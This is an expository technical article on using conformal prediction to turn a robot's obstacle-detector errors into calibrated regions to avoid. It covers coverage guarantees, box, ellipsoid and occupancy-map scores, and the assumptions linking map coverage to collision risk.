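# Conformal prediction for obstacle detection in robots: avoiding every location an obstacle might occupy

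## What is a conformal obstacle set, and how is it calculated?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single prediction with a set of possible answers, large enough to contain the true answer with a probability the user chooses. It works with any predictive model, including neural networks too complex to analyse directly. In robot navigation, the prediction is a detector's estimate of where the obstacles are. The conformal obstacle set is a larger region that covers every location an obstacle might occupy, based on the errors the detector made on earlier, labelled examples. The robot avoids this entire region.

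### The parts of a navigation system

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case, a four-legged robot crossing a furnished room that is new to it. Most indoor systems have roughly the same parts. A depth camera measures the distance to the surfaces in front of it, in this case across a view 70 degrees wide and from one to five metres away. From those measurements, a neural network trained on labelled scenes produces boxes, each meant to enclose one object, such as a chair. Software merges the boxes from successive views into a map of occupied, free and unknown space. Occupied space is what the system has classified as blocked, free space is what it has classified as clear, and unknown space is what the camera has not yet covered because it lies behind an obstacle or outside the field of view. A planner then computes a path through the free space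 and updates it about every second as new measurements arrive.

The planner relies only on this map. A safe planner keeps the robot in free space and out of states from which it can no longer avoid a collision, such as moving too fast to stop before a wall. But proofs that such planners are safe generally assume a correct map. If the detector's box ends 20 centimetres short of a chair's outer leg, the map may mark those 20 centimetres as free space, and the planner can send the robot through them even if it works correctly. A misdetection occurs when the map marks part of a true obstacle as free.

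### Why the detector's own confidence is not enough

Most detectors attach a confidence value between 0 and 1 to each box, but nothing in how that value is produced justifies reading 0.9 as a 90% chance that the box is right. The value is another output of the same network, and training makes it useful for telling better detections from worse ones without tying it to the frequency of errors in a new room. Suppose an engineer squares every confidence value, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81, and adjusts the cut-off for accepting a box to match. The boxes and their ranking stay the same, and the robot hits exactly as many chairs as before. Only a comparison with measured errors could show whether 0.9 or 0.81 was closer to the truth. Dixit and colleagues call the confidences of such models "heuristic".

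Another problem is that the confidence value usually indicates whether an object of some class is present, while a robot needs to know whether the box reaches the object's edges. A chair that the detector misses has no box and so no confidence value.

Training does not ensure that a predicted box contains the whole obstacle, either. Dixit and colleagues point out that the usual training objective for box detectors is symmetric. It divides the overlap of the predicted and true boxes by the total volume they fill together. A box that covers four fifths of a chair and nothing outside it scores 0.8, and so does a box that contains the whole chair and is a quarter too big. A robot passing close by makes a small detour around the oversized box, but it may hit the chair if the box is too small.

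### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The conformal method starts by measuring how wrong the detector tends to be, which the confidence value does not do. Robotics mostly uses split conformal prediction, which splits the labelled data into one part that trains the detector and another, the calibration set, that serves only to measure its errors. Errors measured on the training data would be too small, because a network fits its training examples more closely than new ones.

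With N examples in the calibration set, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the detector on each calibration example and compute one number, the nonconformity score, which grows with the detector's error. For boxes, a natural score is the smallest distance by which the detected box must grow on each side to contain the true obstacle.
2. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose ε, the allowed failure rate, which is an upper limit on the probability that the set misses part of the truth. Take the score at rank k = ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
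4. Enlarge every new detected box by that score on each side. This distance is the margin.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the general definition. Let s(x, y) be the score when the sensor reading is x and the truth is y, and let q be the score at rank k. The conformal set for a new reading x is {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}, which contains every candidate truth whose score would be no larger than q. With the box score above, the candidates are all the obstacles that would fit inside the enlarged box. Together they fill the box exactly, so the box is the set of locations an obstacle might occupy.

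For example, suppose an engineer measures the detector's error on 19 chairs, each in a different room, and gets these scores in metres, sorted from smallest to largest: 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.21, 0.23, 0.26, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.52, 0.88. With ε = 0.10, the rank is 20 × 0.90 = 18. The 18th smallest score is 0.52, so the margin is 0.52 metres. Adding this margin to each side of a detected box 0.60 metres wide makes it 1.64 metres wide.

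That is a lot of floor to rule out when the median error was only 0.16 metres. The margin is large because it depends on the detector's bad cases, and the method adds the same margin to every box. Whether the worst error was 0.53 metres or five metres, the margin would still be 0.52 metres, because the method limits how often the set fails but not how badly.

Higher coverage requires a higher rank. At ε = 0.05 the rank is 19 and the margin jumps to 0.88 metres. At ε = 0.04 the formula gives rank 20, but there are only 19 scores. The margin is then infinite by convention, so the robot would have to treat the whole room as blocked. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey for control engineers, gives the minimum number of examples as N ≥ (1−ε)/ε, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

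Engineers have wide freedom in choosing the score. They can divide each error by an estimate of how hard the scene is, which gives margins that widen with difficulty. They can also build the score from the detector's confidence. This avoids the squaring problem, because the method uses only the order of the scores, and squaring positive numbers does not change their order. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the choice of score is the most important decision in practice. A poor choice does not break the guarantee, but it can make the sets too large to be useful.

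### Why the rank gives the promised coverage

The proof is short and shows what the guarantee depends on. Let S₁, …, S_N be the calibration scores and S_new the score of the next case. The robot cannot compute S_new because it does not know where the obstacle is. But the enlarged box contains the obstacle exactly when S_new is no larger than the margin, so the guarantee depends on where S_new falls among the calibration scores.

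We assume for now that no two of the N+1 scores are equal, and rank them from smallest to largest. If the new case is one more draw of the same kind as the others, the rank of S_new is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to N+1, so the probability that it is at most k is k/(N+1). With k = ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉, that probability is at least 1−ε.

This concerns the rank of S_new among all N+1 scores, whereas the margin is the kth smallest of the N calibration scores alone. However, S_new is within the margin exactly when its rank is at most k. If S_new is no larger than the kth smallest calibration score, at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at most k. If it is larger, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at least k+1. Equal scores can only raise the coverage.

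In the example with 19 chairs, the coverage is 18/20, exactly 90%. The "+1" in the formula matters when there are few calibration examples. With ten examples, the ninth smallest score covers 90% of the calibration set, but it covers a new case with probability 9/11, or about 82%. The formula gives the tenth score instead, for a coverage of 10/11. Without ties, the coverage never exceeds 1−ε by more than 1/(N+1), so for a given score the method adds little beyond what the detector's errors require.

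The proof does not depend on the quality of the detector, the shape of the error distribution or the size of N. A bad detector gets a large margin. The only assumption is exchangeability, which makes every rank equally likely. It means that the calibration examples and the new case could come in any order without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but some dependence is also allowed. For example, engineers could calibrate in 400 randomly chosen rooms of a 500-room hospital, then have the robot work in a random one of the rest. The assumption fails if they calibrate in offices and deploy the robot in a nursery.

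Engineers can also break exchangeability in a less visible way, by choosing the detector or the score after looking at the calibration errors. Both must be fixed beforehand. If a team compares two detectors on the calibration set and keeps the better one, its calibration errors will tend to be slightly smaller than its errors on new cases, so a new case is no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples. Using a separate set of examples to choose the detector avoids the problem.

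Lindemann and colleagues checked the coverage on a simulated robot that had to reach two places whose positions it knew only through noisy sensors. Their score was the larger of the two position errors, and the target coverage was 95%. They repeated the procedure 500 times, each time with a new calibration set and test case. The true positions fell within the computed distance in 96.3% of runs with 100 calibration examples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. With 500 runs, chance shifts these figures by about one percentage point, so all three are consistent with the theory. The simulation satisfies the theory's exchangeability assumption by construction.

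### Coverage for the calibration set actually drawn

As those 500 repetitions show, the 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, which statisticians call marginal coverage. But a company that sells a robot calibrates it once, not before every run. After that, the margin is fixed and so is its coverage, which is perhaps 93% or 86%, though nobody knows exactly. The coverage of new cases given the one calibration set the engineers happened to draw is called calibration-conditional coverage.

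Although its value is unknown, its distribution is not. Let F(t) be the true share of new cases with a score of at most t. Once calibration has fixed the margin at the kth smallest score, the coverage is F of that score. If the examples are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the N values F(S₁), …, F(S_N) behave like N random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage then has the distribution of the kth smallest of N such numbers, and that is a standard one:

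coverage ~ Beta(k, N+1−k), with mean k/(N+1).

The mean of this distribution is the marginal coverage from the rank proof. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail gives the frequency of unlucky calibration sets. The step requires independence. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability alone is too weak, because the sample's quantiles need not settle near the true ones.

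For the 19 chairs, true coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. About 42% of calibration sets of that size would give a true coverage below 90%, and about 8% would give less than 80%. An engineer could not tell from the scores alone whether they had drawn one of those sets.

More data narrow the spread in coverage without removing the problem. Dixit and colleagues used N = 400 environments, each a complete setting in which the robot runs, such as a furnished room, and allowed a failure rate of ε = 0.15. The marginal rule gives 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so it selects the 341st smallest score after rounding up. Coverage then follows Beta(341, 60), with a mean of about 85% and a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Large shortfalls are rare, but about 48% of calibration sets still give coverage below 85%.

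The remedy is to take a higher rank. Coverage falls below 1−ε exactly when at least k of the N calibration scores lie below the true (1−ε) quantile, the value that a share 1−ε of all new scores would not exceed. Each calibration score does so independently with probability 1−ε, so the chance of a bad calibration set is a binomial probability:

P(Binomial(N, 1−ε) ≥ k).

One raises k until this falls to δ, the risk of an unlucky calibration set that one is willing to run. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved an equivalent condition and showed that for continuous scores it is exact. Dixit and colleagues make the same correction in terms of the Beta distribution, with δ = 0.01. (Their main text counts the rank from the largest score; the appendix has the correct, ascending order.)

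For N = 400, ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.01, using the 356th smallest score as the margin leaves a 1.25% chance that coverage falls below 85%, just over the 1% limit. The 357th score lowers that chance to 0.84%, so the margin moves up 16 places, from the 341st score to the 357th. Average coverage rises by four points to 357/401, or 89%, in order to be 99% sure of at least 85%. How much more floor space the robot must avoid depends on how far apart the scores are at that end of the list, and large errors are often widely spaced. Vovk also gives a formula that needs no binomial table, which raises the coverage level by √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)). Here that adds 7.6 points and leads to the 372nd score, 15 places higher than the binomial calculation requires.

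A small calibration set may not be able to support such a statement. With 19 chairs, even setting the threshold at the largest error gives 90% coverage with only 86% confidence, because there is a 0.9¹⁹ chance that all 19 errors lie below the true 90% quantile. Reaching 99% confidence would require at least 44 chairs.

Both kinds of coverage are averages over all the rooms the robot might meet, not guarantees for any particular room. A set with 90% coverage could miss an obstacle in every room that has a glass table, provided such rooms make up no more than a tenth of the total. Vovk gives a similar example of a predictor with a 5% error rate overall that errs for 10% of men and for no women. Building on earlier work by Lei and Wasserman, he shows that no practical method can guarantee coverage for every possible sensor reading without further assumptions. When readings vary continuously,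 a method that did so for all distributions would have to return infinitely large intervals most of the time. A method can guarantee coverage for each of a few groups chosen in advance, such as rooms with and without glass furniture, by computing a separate margin for each. Every group then needs enough calibration examples of its own.

### Origins

Conformal prediction is older than its use with neural networks. *Learning by Transduction*, by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998), modified the support vector machine, then a leading method of classification, so that each prediction came with a measure of the evidence for it. Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk developed the approach further in *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (1999). These early methods had to redo the computation for each possible answer to each new case, which would be impractical for a modern detector. *Inductive Confidence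 Machines for Regression*, by Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues (2002), introduced the split version, which trains the model once. Some of the mathematics dates from the 1940s, when the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out tolerance limits. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the distribution of coverage by treating the split method as a form of these limits. Roboticists began using conformal prediction around 2022 and 2023, for planning among moving agents and for language-model planners that ask a person for help when unsure. Dixit and colleagues then applied it to the boxes of an obstacle detector.

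## How are a detector's errors turned into a region to avoid?

In the example with 19 chairs, the score was a single distance per box, measured in metres on the floor. Many detectors instead output boxes in a camera image, points in space, or a map with a value for every patch of floor, and the score has to fit the output. The score's definition determines whether the 90% applies to one side of a box, one obstacle, or every obstacle in the room. A robot needs it to apply to every obstacle, but many published methods guarantee less.

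### Boxes in a camera image

De Grancey, Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees*, applied conformal prediction to the boxes that a detector draws around pedestrians. Such a box has four coordinates: the left edge x₁, the top edge y₁, the right edge x₂ and the bottom edge y₂, with y counted downwards. With a hat marking the predicted values, the four errors are

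left: x̂₁ − x₁, top: ŷ₁ − y₁, right: x₂ − x̂₂, bottom: y₂ − ŷ₂.

The error on each side is positive when the predicted box stops short of the true box, and negative when it extends past it. The method sorts the N left errors to find a left margin, then does the same for the other three sides.

If each of the four margins fails with probability at most ε, the probability that at least one fails can be as high as 4ε. The Bonferroni correction therefore calibrates each side at ε/4. For ε = 0.10, each margin is the error at rank ⌈0.975(N+1)⌉. The enlarged box then contains the whole true box with probability at least 90%, however the four errors depend on one another. The correction raises the minimum calibration set from 9 examples to 39, so 19 chairs would give infinite margins.

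The correction makes the margins larger than necessary if the sides tend to fail together. If the four sides failed independently, the coverage would be 0.975⁴, or 90.4%, barely above the required 90%. But a detector may well get several sides of a half-hidden pedestrian's box wrong at once. If all the failures coincided, the coverage would be 97.5%.

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, avoided the correction by giving the whole box one score, the largest of its four errors:

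s = max{x̂₁ − x₁, ŷ₁ − y₁, x₂ − x̂₂, y₂ − ŷ₂}.

The true box fits inside the enlarged one exactly when this score is no larger than the margin, so the usual rank for ε applies without dividing ε. Both designs were tested on images of French railway signals, with a target coverage of 90%. For a detector called DiffusionDet, four corrected margins covered 96% of the detected signals and stretched the boxes by an average factor of 1.88 (the square root of the ratio of areas). One common margin covered 92% with a factor of 1.53.

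Using the same margin on all four sides is also wasteful, because the side with the largest errors sets it. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, calibrated the sides separately for a system that finds runways from an approaching aircraft. One of their detectors needed 10.4 pixels on the left and 3.5 at the top. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, used a compromise. They replaced each error with its rank among the calibration errors for the same side, took the highest of the four ranks as the score, and converted the resulting threshold back into a separate distance for each side. This gives larger margins to sides with larger errors and does not count errors several times when they occur together. Mukama (2024), in *(Smaller)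 bounding box prediction regions*, had the same aim but used copulas, which are functions that describe how the errors in different coordinates depend on each other.

The runway tests also show that even an accurate detector needs its boxes enlarged. The two detectors scored 97% and 98% on the usual measure of precision, which accepts a box that overlaps the true one well enough. When Zouzou and colleagues accepted a box only if it also contained the entire runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%, because most of the boxes cut off part of the runway. A robot that relied on such a box to avoid a chair could hit the part left outside. Enlarging the boxes by margins calibrated for 70% coverage raised the scores to between 53% and 57%.

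### Margins that grow with the difficulty

A ten-pixel margin is generous for a distant pedestrian but may be too small for one who fills half the image. The simplest adjustment divides each horizontal error by the predicted box's width and each vertical error by its height, which makes the margin a percentage of the box's size. However, Andéol and colleagues report that de Grancey's team preferred fixed margins for pedestrians because percentage margins around nearby people would be too large to use.

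A more flexible score divides the error by σ̂, an estimate of how uncertain the prediction is:

s = |x̂ − x| / σ̂, which gives the interval x̂ ± qσ̂,

where q is the calibrated score. If q = 2.6, a prediction with σ̂ = 0.05 metres gets a margin of 0.13 metres, and one with σ̂ = 0.20 gets 0.52. The estimate need not have the right overall size. If the network reported half the uncertainty everywhere, all the scores would double, q would double, and the margins would stay the same. What matters is that σ̂ is larger where the errors are larger.

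Without calibration, uncertainty estimates can be far off. Timans and colleagues tested two popular ones: the disagreement among five detectors, and the variance a detector predicts for its own boxes. With a target of 90%, regions built directly from these estimates contained the true box in 49% and 35% of cases, respectively. Regions built with conformal margins contained it in 88% to 89%.

In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) measured how much scaled margins improve on fixed ones. They trained a detector to output a variance for each coordinate and used three sets of driving images: KITTI, with 1,589 predicted boxes; BDD, with 37,189; and CODA, which collects unusual road scenes, with 4,931. In each of 100 random splits, they used 80% of the data for calibration and 20% for testing. They allowed a failure rate of 10% for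 each of a box's four coordinates, so the guarantee for a whole box was only 60%.

| Dataset | Coverage, fixed margin | Coverage, scaled margin | Overlap, fixed margin | Overlap, scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

The overlap is the area shared by the enlarged and true boxes divided by the total area they cover together, so needless enlargement lowers it. Correcting the variances against measured errors before using them changed little. The most detailed correction lowered coverage on CODA to 69% and raised the overlap to 51.1%.

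Every result is well above the guaranteed 60%. If the four sides failed independently, coverage would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the coverage above that suggests that the sides tend to fail together. The overlap figures are harder to compare, because the scaled boxes also covered two or three points less, and slightly smaller boxes would raise the overlap anyway. A further test on KITTI is fairer because, at 5% per coordinate, both kinds of margin covered 88% of the boxes. The overlap was 59.0% with fixed margins and 70.2% with scaled ones, so scaling produces tighter boxes for the same coverage, at least on that dataset.

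Ries and colleagues use the absolute error as the score, so a predicted edge that lies too far out raises the margin as much as one that lies too far in. Only an edge that lies too far in leaves part of an obstacle outside the box, so a team that wants a region to avoid can use the signed errors instead, which makes that region somewhat smaller.

### Margins when the class is uncertain

Detectors make different errors on different kinds of object, so engineers may want one margin for chairs and another for tables. Calibrating each class on its own examples gives the target coverage within each class. But the robot has to choose a margin using the predicted class, so if the detector labels a table as a chair, the robot will use the wrong margin.

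Timans and colleagues solve this in two steps. First they calibrate the class labels. The score of a calibration object is 1 − p̂(y), where p̂(y) is the probability that the network assigned to the true class y. With q(y) as the calibrated score for that class, the label set of a new object is

{y : p̂(y) ≥ 1 − q(y)}.

Then they enlarge the box by the largest margin of any class in the set. If chairs need 0.20 metres and tables 0.50, an object whose set is {chair, table} gets 0.50. The margin is large enough even if the most probable label is wrong, as long as the true class is in the set.

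They allowed a failure rate of 1% for the labels and 10% for the boxes, and multiplied the two success rates to get a joint coverage of 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1%. The multiplication assumes that the two steps fail independently. Ries and colleagues object that a distant or partly hidden object is harder both to classify and to locate, so they assume only that the two successes are not negatively correlated. The choice of assumption makes little difference in practice, since adding the failure rates, which requires no assumption, gives 89%.

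On three datasets of everyday and street scenes, the label sets contained at most about four classes on average, and both steps reached their target coverage. Including every class also reached the target, but with much larger boxes. Using only the most probable label gave smaller boxes but covered the true class too rarely.

### Objects without a box

All these margins start from a predicted box. To measure an error, researchers first have to pair each true object with a prediction, and they usually accept a pair only above some minimum overlap, such as 0.3 for the railway signals and 0.5 for Timans and colleagues. A true object without a partner drops out of the calibration. The result is a guarantee for detected objects only, as both groups and Mukama acknowledge:

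P(box covers the object | detector found the object) ≥ 1 − ε.

If a detector finds 80% of the chairs and its margins cover 90% of those, only 72% of all chairs are covered. A stricter pairing rule shrinks the margin without improving the detector, because it removes the worst errors from the calibration set.

The alternative is to score each image as a whole. The score is the smallest margin by which the boxes must grow to cover all the objects, including any the detector missed. If the detector misses a chair, another box has to grow until it covers the chair, perhaps across half the room. If the detector draws no boxes in an image that contains objects, no margin is large enough and the score is infinite. When more than a fraction ε of the calibration images have infinite scores, the calibrated margin is infinite too.

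In the railway tests, Andéol and colleagues required the enlarged boxes to cover at least three quarters of the signals in an image, with a probability of 90%. Two of their three ready-made detectors could not reach this target however much their boxes were enlarged, because too many images had no box above the confidence threshold of 0.3. The third, DiffusionDet, reached it, but its boxes had to grow by a factor of 9.8, compared with 1.5 when only detected signals counted. YOLOv5m, which had extra training on railway images, produced few boxes, but they were accurate. It therefore needed the least enlargement for detected signals, a factor of 1.3, but on whole images it needed a factor of 26, the most of any detector that reached the target.

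A small margin is weak evidence of safety if the calibration set contains only detected objects. For a robot, the score has to include every obstacle in the environment, and Dixit and colleagues also compute it over all the positions from which the robot might look.

### Calibrating the confidence threshold as well

A detector may miss an object because it discarded the object's box. Detectors propose many candidate boxes and keep those with confidence above a threshold that the user picks, such as 0.5. If the chair's box had a confidence of 0.2, a threshold below 0.2 would keep it. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) choose this threshold by calibration too, in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*.

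They build on conformal risk control, which replaces the distinction between covered and not covered by a loss between 0 and 1. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration image i, where a larger setting λ means more or bigger boxes. The method takes the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + L_N(λ) + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ ε.

The extra 1 counts the new image as a total failure. The expected loss on a new image is then at most ε, provided the loss never rises as λ grows. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule gives the same rank as before.

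The sequential version first lowers the confidence threshold until the average loss from discarded boxes is small enough. This loss can be defined, for example, as 1 whenever fewer boxes remain than there are true objects. It then keeps that threshold fixed and looks for a margin that makes the location loss small enough.

Both steps use the same images, so the threshold depends on the data that calibrate the margin. To keep the guarantee valid, the method computes two thresholds. The detector operates with the lower one, which is computed by counting the unseen image as a failure. The higher one is computed by counting that image as a success and is used only to calibrate the margin. The margin is then large enough for a detector that keeps fewer boxes than the one in operation. An extra box can also raise the loss by changing which box is matched to which object, so the method uses the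 largest loss found at the current threshold or any lower one.

The meaning of the guarantee depends on the location loss. Andéol and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 everyday photographs, half for calibration and half for testing, with a limit of 5% on the location loss. When the loss was the average share of each object's area left uncovered, the boxes grew by a factor of 1.06. When it was the share of objects not completely covered, they grew by a factor of 1.58. The measured losses were 5.1% and 4.9%, respectively. These are the best results among many combinations of settings, and a notable share of the others produced boxes as large as the image.

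The loss based on area is too weak for a robot. If 5% of every chair stuck out of its box, the average loss would be 5%, but the robot could hit every chair. A suitable loss would be 1 whenever any part of an obstacle is uncovered. The method also controls only what the detector misses. In the test, the strictest rule for the threshold kept 26 boxes per image, and the method does not limit how many of these enclose empty space and block the robot's path. A lower threshold cannot recover an object for which the detector proposed no box, so another box has to grow to cover it, as before.

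### From pixels to metres

A margin in pixels must be converted to metres before a planner can use it. At a distance of Z metres, a length of p pixels corresponds to pZ/f metres, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For an image 640 pixels wide with a 70-degree horizontal field of view, f is about 457. A margin of ten pixels is then about 2 centimetres at a distance of 1 metre, and about 11 centimetres at 5 metres.

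The greater difficulty is that a box in an image does not give the obstacle's distance. The obstacle could be anywhere in a wedge of space that widens away from the camera. The software has to add the distance, using a depth camera or the point where the object seems to touch the floor. The landing system that Zouzou and colleagues describe has three stages. The first detects the runway and draws a box around it, the second locates the runway's corners inside the box, and the third calculates the aircraft's position from the corners. The conformal guarantee covers only the first stage. Similarly, a guarantee on a robot's image box does not cover its depth estimate. If that estimate places a chair 30 centimetres too far away, the map marks the floor under the front of the chair as free, even though the image box contains the whole chair.

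Engineers can calibrate the distance separately from the box and add the two failure rates, for example 5% for each. Alternatively, they can run the whole conversion on the calibration examples and measure the final error in metres on the ground. The second method needs only one score, which includes the errors from every stage.

### Ellipsoids around measured points

Some systems avoid the image box and work directly with the points that a depth sensor measures in space. Dong, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, fit the smallest ellipsoid around the points of each obstacle. An ellipsoid with centre μ consists of all positions p for which

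F(p) = (p − μ)ᵀQ(p − μ) ≤ 1,

where the matrix Q sets the lengths and directions of its axes. Because of sensor noise, some of the true points may lie outside. The score is the largest value of F at any true point, or 1 if all of them lie inside. With Δ as the calibrated score, the region to avoid is {p : F(p) ≤ Δ}. F grows with the square of the distance from the centre, so each axis becomes longer by a factor of √Δ.

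In the simulation, 5,000 calibration examples and ε = 0.05 gave Δ = 1.346, which makes each axis of the ellipsoids 16% longer. The robot succeeded in 96.1% of runs with the enlarged ellipsoids and 90.7% with the original ones. Because the enlargement is proportional, an obstacle that extends 20 centimetres from its centre gains 3 centimetres, while one that extends two metres gains 32. Sensor noise does not generally grow with obstacle size, so failures probably occur more often with small obstacles.

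The guarantee covers only the true positions of the measured points of one obstacle, so it does not extend to the obstacle's far side, which the sensor cannot see. With ten obstacles in the room, each covered with a probability of 95%, the guaranteed probability of covering all ten is only 50%. Scoring each calibration room by the obstacle with the largest error would give 95% for the whole room, but with a larger Δ.

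### Maps that need no boxes

An ellipsoid still requires the software to recognise that a group of points is an obstacle. Other networks skip this step and output a value for every location. One kind predicts d̂(p), the distance from the point p to the nearest obstacle. At a point inside an obstacle the true distance is zero, so any positive prediction there is an error in the dangerous direction. The score of a room is the largest such error:

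s = max d̂(p) over all truly occupied points p.

The robot then avoids every point where d̂(p) ≤ q. In a new room, this region contains all the obstacles with probability at least 1 − ε. If the network predicts 15 centimetres of clearance at the tip of a chair leg and less at every other occupied point, the room's score is 15 centimetres.

Another kind of network divides the floor into cells and predicts the probability p̂(c) that cell c is occupied. The score is one minus the lowest probability at any truly occupied cell, and the robot avoids all cells where p̂(c) ≥ 1 − q. The event is again that the region contains every occupied cell in the room. This method resembles the calibrated confidence threshold, but every cell has a value, so a low enough threshold can include even a chair the network overlooked. If the network gives the chair's cells a probability of 0.03, however, the threshold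 has to drop to 0.03 to include them, and the region may then also include a lot of empty floor.

The label sets that Timans and colleagues use for objects also work for cells. The labels are now "free" and "occupied", and a cell counts as passable only if its set is exactly {free}. Suppose calibration has shown that every label with a probability of at least 0.15 belongs in the set. A map with four cells might look like this:

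| Cell | Probability of free | Probability of occupied | Label set | Passable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.03 | {free} | yes |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 | {free, occupied} | no |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 | {free, occupied} | no |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | {occupied} | no |

A cut-off at 0.5 would have let the robot enter both A and B. With a more accurate network, the calibrated cut-off can rise above 0.5, and a cell with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 may then get an empty set. The robot avoids that cell too, because the rule requires an exact match and an empty set isn't one. With only two labels, the sets are equivalent to a threshold on occupancy. They become more useful with further labels, such as grass or stairs.

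If the calibration examples are single cells, the guarantee applies only to a single cell. At ε = 0.10, the probability that all four sets in the table contain the true label could be as low as 60%, and for a map with thousands of cells the same calculation gives no guarantee. Averaging over cells can also hide missed obstacles. If 95% of cells are free, a method could reach 95% coverage while marking every obstacle as free. Calibrating only on occupied cells removes this second problem, because at least a share 1 − ε of occupied cells must then have "occupied" in their sets.

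To cover a whole room, the score has to come from the worst occupied cell in each calibration room. Each room then counts as one example towards N. Cells in one room share the same lighting and furniture, so 400 rooms with 10,000 cells each provide 400 examples, not four million.

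## Why does avoiding the whole set limit the risk of collision?

A score taken over the whole room gives a guarantee about the map: with probability at least 1 − ε, the region to avoid contains every obstacle. The step from there to collisions is a short deduction. Suppose that throughout a run the region contains every obstacle the robot has seen, and that the robot never enters the region or any space it has not yet seen. Then the robot is always in a place without an obstacle, so it cannot hit one. A collision can only happen in a run in which coverage failed, and therefore

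P(collision) ≤ P(coverage fails at some point in the run) ≤ ε.

A misdetection does not always lead to a collision. If the map marks the space occupied by a chair leg as free, the robot may still pass on the other side of the room. The collision rate is therefore usually lower than the misdetection rate, but the difference depends on the robot's routes, and the theory does not quantify it. The bound also does not guarantee that the robot will reach its destination, since a robot that never moves satisfies it too.

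The argument combines two results that can be proved separately. In *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018) call a planner safe only if every action it chooses stays in free space in every environment consistent with the robot's observations so far. This definition rules out any chance of collision, but it assumes a sensor that makes no errors. Dixit and colleagues use the same planner but replace the perfect sensor with a calibrated detector, whose map is correct with probability 1 − ε.

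### What the deduction assumes

The premises are more numerous than the short argument suggests:

1. The new environment is exchangeable with the calibration environments.
2. The region contains all the obstacles in view each time the robot updates its map, not just one obstacle at one moment.
3. The obstacles do not move.
4. The robot knows its own position, so it puts the boxes in the right place on the map and itself in the right place among them.
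5. The robot's actual motion stays within a known distance of the planned one, and the planner leaves room for this error and for the robot's body.
6. The robot starts in space that is really free.
7. The planner treats unknown space as blocked.
8. The planner keeps the robot out of states from which it can no longer avoid a collision.

Calibration accounts only for the detector's errors, so ε does not include the chance that the robot loses track of its position or the planner fails. If the robot loses track of its position in 1% of runs, the bound on the probability of collision rises from ε to ε + 0.01.

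Dixit and colleagues relax two of the idealisations. To handle errors in the robot's motion, they plan so that it can still avoid a collision under the largest error they allow for. They treat sensor noise as part of the environment, so a calibration room consists of the furniture plus the sensor's error at each position. This allows the errors to grow with distance or to be similar at neighbouring positions. However, each position has only one fixed error, so if the robot takes two different depth images from the same place, the calibration covers only one of them. They suggest adding time to the robot's state, which would multiply the number of cases to check.

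### One failure rate for the whole run

Suppose that each box contains its object with 95% probability in a single camera frame. With five objects, the failure probabilities add up to at most 25%, so the boxes cover all five with a probability of at least 75%. This is the union bound, which also underlies the Bonferroni correction. After four frames there are 20 pairs of object and frame, so the sum reaches 100% and the bound no longer guarantees anything. A robot that updates its map every half-second reaches this point in two seconds.

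The true probability could be much better than that. If all the failures occurred in the same 5% of rooms, the detector would still cover everything throughout the run in the other 95%. If failures were independent across the 1,000 pairs of object and frame, the probability of a run without any failures would be 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²³. The failures are surely not independent, because successive frames show the same chair from nearly the same place, but a guarantee for each object and frame doesn't determine how much they coincide. Guaranteeing 95% for the whole run with the union bound would require a failure rate of 0.005% for each pair, and at least 19,999 calibration examples.

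Published guarantees often omit this step. Dong and colleagues want the robot to avoid all surrounding obstacles throughout an interval of time, but their theorem covers only one obstacle in one measurement.

To avoid adding failure rates, we can extend the single score per room to the whole run by taking the largest error over all obstacles and views. The rank argument then applies once per run. The margin becomes larger because it has to cover the largest error in the run.

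### The planner decides what the detector sees

The largest error in a run still depends on the route. Suppose a detector misplaces a chair by at most 10 centimetres when the robot is in the doorway and at most 15 centimetres when it is in the middle of the room, but by 70 centimetres when it is in a corner behind a table. During calibration, the robot uses the detector's original boxes. The direct route is open, so the robot never visits the corner, and the calibrated margin is 15 centimetres. Once the boxes are 15 centimetres larger on each side, the direct route is too narrow and the planner sends the robot round by the corner, where the error is much larger than the margin.

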